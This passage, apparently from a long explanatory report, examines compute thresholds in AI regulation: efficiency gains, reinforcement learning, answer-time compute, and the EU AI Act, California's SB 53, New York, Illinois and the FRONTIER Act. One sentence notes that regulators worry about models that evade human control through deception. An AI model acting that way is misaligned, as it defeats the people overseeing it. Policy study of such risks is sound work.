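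Some of the apparent saving can come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Hooker gives this as one reason small models have improved so much. The small model's compute total leaves out what was used to train the larger one, so part of the efficiency gain depends on someone having trained a large model first.

Even the lowest estimate is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If a skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would bring it within reach of a 10^25 FLOP run in about 25 months. At 6 times a year it would take about 15 months, and at 10 times, one year. Cheaper hardware also makes such runs affordable to more developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold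 efficiency gain, the cost of reaching a given skill would fall by about three quarters each year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that hardware and software progress will erode many forms of compute-based regulation.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds speed up this process by giving companies another reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish evasion from ordinary technical progress, and companies already have a strong reason to save compute because it is expensive. But a dangerous model can fall below the line whatever the developer's motive for saving compute.

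Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but many more developers could then afford to train models above it. Lowering a 10^25 FLOP line by a factor of three a year from August 2024, when the EU's AI Act entered into force, would have brought it to about 9 × 10^23 by October 2026, which is less than PaLM used. Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons to move thresholds in either direction. Lowering them would keep them tied to a given level of capability, while raising them would spare small developers. Raising them would also make sense if regulators learned that models above the line were safe or if society became better at defending itself.

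Whether a threshold should move up or down over time depends on what it is meant to track. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities that no model has shown before can concentrate on the largest new models and raise the threshold as they grow. Transformer's article recommends this approach if tests at one level find nothing dangerous. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a known dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to produce, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

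### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting each version would be a burden.

Heim and Koessler recognize that a little training after pretraining can have a large effect, and cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unimproved model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future gains of this kind, without adding the later compute to the total.

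That advice has become less reliable as developers have expanded reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article, reports that training after pretraining had grown so much that its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. If a model needs 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, later training worth 1% or even 14% of that would leave the total below 10^25. If later training exceeded about 43%, the model would cross a 10^25 threshold under a rule that counts all training, but not under one that counts only pretraining.

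Counting all the compute would close that gap, but it would not restore the old relationship between compute and capability. According to the same article, companies could for a time use reinforcement learning to get improvements that would have taken far more compute through pretraining. A combined total treats every operation as equally valuable, so two models with the same total could differ considerably in capability because their developers divided the compute differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

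### Computation at answer time

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can produce many answers and another program can pick the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters or its training compute.

Answering a single question can take a large amount of compute, which a training-compute threshold does not count. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, since only the forward pass is necessary. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP, while 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, 2,000 times as much.

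*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. The second model would fall below even the PaLM-scale line. The paper offers these figures as a possibility and reports no experiment behind them, so they show how a threshold could miss a capable model but not how often this happens.

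Information supplied after training can also affect how dangerous a model is. Hooker notes that users can now give some models entire books along with a question, and that developers can connect a model to a searchable collection of documents. If those documents contain sensitive biological data, the model may become more dangerous with almost no additional training.

Transformer's defence of thresholds suggests that regulators could also count the computation a model uses to answer requests. This is harder than counting training compute because the amount varies with each use. One customer may ask for a quick reply while another pays for a thousand attempts, and neither amount is known before release. The cost of the extra computation offers some protection, since someone must pay it every time. That would limit widespread misuse more than a single well-funded attacker who needed only a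 few good answers.

Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for identifying potentially powerful models, but insufficient without rules for how people use the models later. Bommasani and colleagues list the shift towards answer-time computation among the weaknesses of compute thresholds, and similarly conclude that such thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an initial filter.

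### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer. Transformer's 2025 article reports an estimate by Epoch AI that GPT-5, although the better model, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier models in the series had each been about 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A compute threshold between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have selected GPT-4.5 for testing and missed GPT-5, the stronger model. A two-stage filter cannot correct that kind of miss. A threshold below both models would have selected both.

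The case is clear evidence against using compute to rank models made with different methods, but much weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' questions and test new methods. Reinforcement learning could improve models with less compute at the time, so the company had reason to choose it even if a much larger pretraining run would also have produced a better model.

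As Transformer reports it, the estimate compares only pretraining, so it does not show how far apart the models were once later training is included. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from these two releases how much of GPT-5's advantage came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining methods.

xAI's Grok 4, from the same year, is a similar case. According to Transformer, xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI's methods were less efficient. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

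The researchers at Epoch AI did not expect the reversal to last. They thought spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. If large pretraining runs become the cheaper way to improve models again, compute may become a better guide to which new models are most capable. A line fixed in 2023 or 2024 would still grow out of date as methods improved.

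## How did policy move from named models to fixed amounts of compute?

Before 10^26 FLOP became a common threshold, prominent proposals for restraining AI set limits by comparison with existing models. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

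The letter did not define "more powerful", and critics objected that nobody knew what the phrase meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued nine days later that most researchers considered total training computation a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs "exceeding some threshold". It did not suggest a figure.

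The same FAQ described the proposal as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Power, size and compute are different measures and can rank models differently. PaLM 2-L, for example, is more powerful than PaLM but probably has fewer parameters, so a ban on models "larger" than PaLM could have missed it, while a ban on more powerful models would have included it.

People outside OpenAI also could not replace GPT-4's name with its compute, because the company had not published the figure. In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI that GPT-4 had used about 7,000% more compute than GPT-3. That is 71 times as much, or roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 had used about eight times as much compute as the next-largest model in the comparison, Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematics.

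A pause on training runs that used more compute than GPT-4's would therefore have allowed developers to train another model with as much compute as PaLM. Yet the Future of Life Institute also named PaLM and GPT-4 among the most advanced models of the day. It recommended that governments require a full risk assessment before a developer could use large amounts of specialised computing power, but again it did not specify an amount.

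### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Inflection had published its compute classes a month earlier. The companies promised, among other things, to test major new models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

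The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited its promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than any already released. The released models it named were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. It did not name the original PaLM, which Inflection had used for its line.

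A new language model fell within this scope only if it was more capable than every released model, so in practice the threshold was GPT-4, the most capable model on the list. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not apply to a new system that was only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently did not apply to narrow-purpose systems either.

Inflection ranked Inflection-2 second in the world and put Inflection-2.5 at about 94% of GPT-4's average performance, so by its own account neither model was above the frontier. The company could therefore keep its promise without testing either model, though it may have tested them anyway.

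The word "overall" caused another difficulty, because models have different strengths. Inflection-1 scored higher than PaLM on MMLU but lower on WinoGrande, and the commitments did not specify which tests counted or how to weigh them. Some names were also ambiguous. PaLM 2, for instance, came in several sizes.

It was also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would cover more and more models as the industry overtook GPT-4. If it meant the release date, they would cover only models that set a new record, and a company could release a very capable second-best model without any of the promised tests. The White House left the companies to interpret the clause.

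Comparing models directly would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, unlike a count of pretraining compute. But models can be tested only once they exist, which is too late for a rule about whether training may begin.

### The proposal of 10^26 FLOP

The figure of 10^26 appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published the same month as the commitments. The paper proposed rules for general-purpose models that might threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers would register their work with the government, assess the risks before release and let outside experts examine their models. The paper also discussed requiring licences.

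Such rules need a definition that a developer can apply before training. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that one simple option was to treat any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous, but they stressed that they had no definite recommendation. PaLM was trained with about a fortieth of that amount.

They chose compute for much the same reasons that Heim and Koessler gave a year later. They were less explicit about why they chose a number as high as 10^26. They did not think any broadly capable model yet had the dangerous abilities that concerned them, so it made sense to put the line above existing models. They also estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, well beyond the means of small companies and universities.

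The paper also used the same figure to mark a possible exemption for every model below it. An exemption relies on a weaker claim about what compute can show. Small developers can be sure that the rules do not apply to them, but the regulator must still decide which models above the line are dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues also considered a more careful version of the named-model approach. Regulators would identify the most capable models that had proved safe and apply the rules only to new models likely to surpass them. This line would move automatically as evidence accumulated, but it is hard to predict which models will surpass it. A new model might use less compute and data than a safe one but a much better algorithm, and regulators would need sensitive technical information to judge whether it was likely to be more capable.

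They also foresaw two problems with a compute threshold. The first was algorithmic progress, so they suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as new models improved on standard tests, much as some US laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. The second was that a developer could release a model just below the threshold for anyone to download, and someone else could then train it past the threshold.

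Their possible remedy for open releases was to place some minimal requirements on models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. They would have covered an open release of PaLM only if they started at 10^24.

The paper had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Sara Hooker was also an author, a year before she published her criticism of compute thresholds. The paper stated that not every author endorsed every claim, which makes her later criticism less of a contradiction.

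### Three American measures

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order introduced the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The table shows the order's two thresholds and those of two later measures, California's Senate Bill 1047 and a federal export regulation known as the AI Diffusion rule. None of the three measures is in force.

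| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Consequence of crossing it | Outcome | PaLM's compute relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general models | 10^26 | reports to the government | revoked, January 2025 | about 1/40 |
| Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | reports to the government | revoked, January 2025 | about 25 times, but PaLM was not a biological model |
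| SB 1047, new models | 10^26 | safety duties for the developer | vetoed, September 2024 | about 1/40 |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning of a covered model | 3 × 10^25 | the result counts as a separate covered model | vetoed, September 2024 | about 1/12 |
| AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 | export licence for the weights of closed models | rescission announced, May 2025 | about 1/40 |

The executive order required developers above the threshold to report their training plans, their safety test results and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for these reports. It had earlier proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Both were still proposals when President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

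The order's description of dangerous models closely resembles the white paper's. Both refer to non-experts making biological or chemical weapons, to powerful cyberattacks, and to models that evade human control through deception. The similar wording suggests that the officials drew on the paper or on the same discussions, but it does not explain why they chose 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* groups the order with proposals to set the line above any model already in use, and puts 10^26 at about five times GPT-4's compute.

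A much lower general threshold would have covered many more models. According to the same article, there were only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written. It argues that a low threshold is unwarranted because the smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks. The order's separate threshold for biology reflected the concern that a specialised model could be dangerous without being large.

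Other governments continued to use existing models as their measure. On the day Biden signed the order, G7 leaders agreed a voluntary code, with no compute threshold, for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". At its AI Safety Summit in November, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Unlike "more powerful than", this wording included the leading models of the time, and the government acknowledged that it covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

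California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, which was close to the white paper's estimate for a run of that size. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut their models down.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would also have become responsible for the result as its developer. Below that amount, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original model. The threshold was extremely high for fine-tuning, about 12 times the compute Google used to pretrain PaLM.

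The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He was therefore objecting partly to the use of compute as a measure of danger, which a different threshold would not have addressed. California still used 10^26 again in a law it enacted in 2025.

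In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, mainly to control where advanced chips and models could go. The rule would have required a company to get a licence before sending the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations to many foreign destinations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The same amount of compute had now served as a trigger for reporting, safety planning and export control, although the government may have reason to know about a model without having reason to block its export.

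In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard for additional scrutiny, although the European Union had chosen 10^25. He expected the threshold to rise so that it would still affect only a few systems. He thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the threshold, was possible by 2030. Anderljung and colleagues had instead suggested a formula to lower the threshold.

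### Proposed international limits

The thresholds in proposed international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI. Four of them, with lead authors Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre, contain compute thresholds. Most of these four have two levels. A developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring above the lower one, and training is prohibited above the higher one.

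| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) | A PaLM-sized run, by total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | prohibited, at 2.5 times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none listed | 10^25 | permitted, at a quarter of the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | permitted without a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | permitted without a licence |

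The proposed compute thresholds for prohibiting training differ by a factor of 1,000. Under the strictest proposal, Google could not have trained PaLM, and GPT-3 would have required monitoring. Inflection-1, at an estimated 8 × 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, would have been close to the limit. Under the two most permissive proposals, a developer could obtain a licence to train a model with almost 400 times PaLM's compute.

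Koopmanschap and Barten also list these proposals' limits on processing speed, measured in FLOP/s, which would change the result for PaLM. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, and Aguirre above 10^18. The 6,144 chips that trained PaLM had a combined peak speed of about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so both proposals would have regulated the run after all. If the limits applied to the useful speed the chips achieved, about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the run would have exceeded only the lower one.

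Speed limits let a regulator act on a large cluster before it has finished training anything. How strict they are depends on how they relate to the limit on total compute. A cluster running continuously at Aguirre's licensing speed would take about 116 days to reach his licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the speed set by Miotti and colleagues, it would take more than three years, so their rules would often require a licence for the hardware long before any single run needed one.

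Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so the hardware limit roughly matches the proposal's lower limit on training. Limits this low would cover far more organisations than an American-style threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and small clusters are harder for inspectors to find.

The strictest proposal would also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training after pretraining, about 4% of the compute used to pretrain PaLM. This addresses the loophole that Anderljung and colleagues noticed in 2023, because a developer could not keep training a permitted model until it became one the agreement was meant to prevent.

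## How do current laws count compute and decide who is a frontier developer?

The European Union and several American states now have laws with compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act classifies models, and a company takes on extra duties for each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law classifies companies. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and its revenue determines whether it is a large one. New York and Illinois have largely copied California. The difference between classifying models and classifying companies matters most when a company's best model used less compute than an earlier one, as may have happened with GPT-5.

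### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but its definition of them includes no compute threshold. The European Commission suggested one in its 2025 guidelines. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. The Commission based the figure on eight models with between 0.6 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would clearly qualify.

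The Act places some general-purpose models in a higher category, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Providers of open models in this category also lose an exemption from some of the paperwork. A model belongs in the category if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

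The 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed, but the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. In 2023 a model just above the threshold was close to the top of the field, since GPT-4 had used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. As the standard rises, a new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is less and less likely to have the abilities that the threshold is supposed to indicate.

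A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main pretraining run begins. The notice must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation. A company whose estimate is below the line must keep counting compute during training and after release, because later training can push the model over it.

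The company can attach an argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. It must supply evidence, such as test scores or forecasts of them, and the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be easier to argue for than one at 10^26. Safety measures count towards the company's duty to reduce systemic risk but do not support this argument, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The company's duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the argument.

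The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold and add test scores or other indicators without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a form of secondary legislation. This power is meant to keep the rules current as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient.

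These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the Act, so companies have good reason to count compute the same way.

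### What the EU total includes

The guidelines' general rule is that a company should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission applies this rule.

| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
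| Training earlier models whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Training a larger model whose output teaches this one |
| | Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find those 10. It doesn't have to count the compute for synthetic data that is public. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute to generate identical data and report different totals because only one of them published it. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from everything else on the internet.

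The treatment of distillation has a larger effect. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model. If the large model uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating the data takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total includes that amount but not the large model's training compute, which is 250 times as much.

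The guidelines count compute more narrowly for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, including only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore does not count. As a result, a model can have two correct totals, one for deciding whether it is general-purpose and another for deciding whether the Act presumes systemic risk.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so the part of Inflection-2's training that used 8-bit numbers would count in full. It also excludes repeated calculations, so Google would have to use the lower of its two utilisation figures for PaLM.

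A company can choose its own method, but it must document its assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin can be difficult to meet. For PaLM, chip-hours and measured utilisation give an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the lower limit of the margin at about 2.7 × 10^24. If the true total was 2.5 × 10^24, the estimate would just miss the margin.

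The margin also makes the line less sharp, because a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. Inflection-2, which Inflection reported at about 10^25, could be on either side of the line.

### Modifying someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original total, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Google used to pretrain PaLM. The Commission says that few modifications are currently large enough, but it expects more as developers use more compute for them.

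Read literally, the one-third test can leave nobody required to notify the Commission about a model above the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. But the addition is 31% of the original, so the company does not become the provider, and the original developer is not responsible for another company's training. If the company had added 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37.5%, it would have become the provider of a model above the threshold.

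The result also depends on who does the additional training. If the original developer had added the same 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have counted under the guidelines as further training of the same model, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission.

### California's two steps

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law keeps the 10^26 figure from the vetoed SB 1047 but drops that bill's condition on a model's cost.

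*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Because the definition includes integer (whole-number) operations, a developer's choice of arithmetic does not change whether an operation counts.

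The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The EU's approach is similar, but this law does not mention synthetic data, distillation or a margin of error.

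Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started training one, is a frontier developer. The definition includes a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, so a developer can qualify before its training run reaches 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding this status by training models through a subsidiary with little revenue.

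The words "has used" also seem to protect companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a start-up uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26. The total is above the threshold, so the fine-tuned model seems to count as a frontier model. But the start-up itself has used only a thousandth of the threshold amount, so it is probably not a frontier developer. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

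All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report. Usually every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

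SB 53 places legal duties on both large and smaller frontier developers, but only large ones face the state's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees can still sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

The transparency report does not have to include training compute. AGORA's text lists items such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. At most, a reader can infer from a report that the developer thinks its model exceeded 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission receives a figure, but the notification rule does not require the company to publish it.

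By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The department can only recommend changes, so the compute threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature changes it.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

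New York originally had a different test. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The law also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A company was a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute in total.

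Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost the same as California's. They drop the rule on distilled models and identify large developers by revenue instead of spending on compute.

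Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee in September. The table compares the three measures with California's.

| Measure | Status | Compute threshold | Test for a larger developer | Outside check | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
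| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million in the previous year | no | no |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | same as California | no | every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | enacted in 2026 | largely follows California and New York | same as California | yearly audit from January 2028 | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | bill | 10^26 | over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | yearly audit | every year |
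| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | bill | 10^26 | over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | yearly audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation | every year |

The state laws differ less in whom they regulate than in what they require. New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Its law also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

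Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies only to companies above the revenue line. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to give employees an anonymous channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's version as going beyond California's protections. The audits are therefore the more important difference between the two states' laws.

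The FRONTIER Act would change who counts as a large developer, because it would judge size mainly by how much a developer spends on AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that this would direct the rules at a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone.

A retailer with $10 billion in annual revenue that spends $150 million to train a single model above 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer in California but not under the bill, because it has spent too little on AI. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the bill but not in California. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not be large under either, however capable its model.

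Each of these companies would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a model above the threshold. Unlike California's penalties, the bill's penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would also apply to the smaller companies.

Unusually, the bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms, although these are often a reason to lower a threshold. If a dangerous ability became possible with 10^25 operations, the department could not extend the rules to cover it unless Congress passed a new law.

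### A stronger model below the line

An example shows the difference between regulating companies and regulating models. Suppose a company with $800 million in annual revenue trains Model A with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, it uses better methods to train Model B from scratch, which is more capable but takes only 6 × 10^25 operations.

Under California's SB 53, the company became a frontier developer by training Model A, and the law has no rule for losing that status. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. But most of its duties concern only its frontier models, which do not include Model B.

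| Duty under SB 53 | What it follows | Does it cover Model B? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | the company's frontier models | no |
| Publish a transparency report at release | each new frontier model | no |
| Summarise risks from internal use | the company's frontier models | no |
| Report critical safety incidents | the company's frontier models | no, but the law encourages it |
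| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | the company's frontier models | no |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | the company | yes |

The last row differs because the employment part of AGORA's text of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "foundation" models, while the rest of the law uses "frontier" models. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents could therefore report a serious danger from Model B, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. If a company that had never crossed 10^26 operations trained an identical model, SB 53 would not protect its employees.

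The company would still have all its duties for Model A. It could also choose to apply its safety framework to Model B, perhaps to reassure customers, but the stricter legal requirements would apply to Model A, the weaker model.

New York's amended law gives much the same result, except that it has no whistleblower provisions. The federal bill's rules on release reports and incidents apply to frontier models, so they would not cover Model B either.

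If the company had made Model B by training Model A for another 6 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.8 × 10^26, and Model B would be a frontier model with the full set of duties. If the company had instead trained Model B on text written by Model A, the California and New York definitions would not explicitly count Model A's training. New York's original law would have covered this case, since training with 6 × 10^25 operations costs far more than $5 million at the prices given earlier.

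The EU AI Act presumes that Model B poses systemic risk, whoever trained it, because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company has to notify the Commission about both models and meet the same duties for each. If Model B's training had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply to it, even though the company had also trained Model A.

A model below the compute thresholds could still qualify because of its abilities. But until the Commission adopts other indicators, companies have to notify the Commission only about models that reach a compute threshold, so it would probably have to identify and designate a smaller model itself.

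### Disputes over the count

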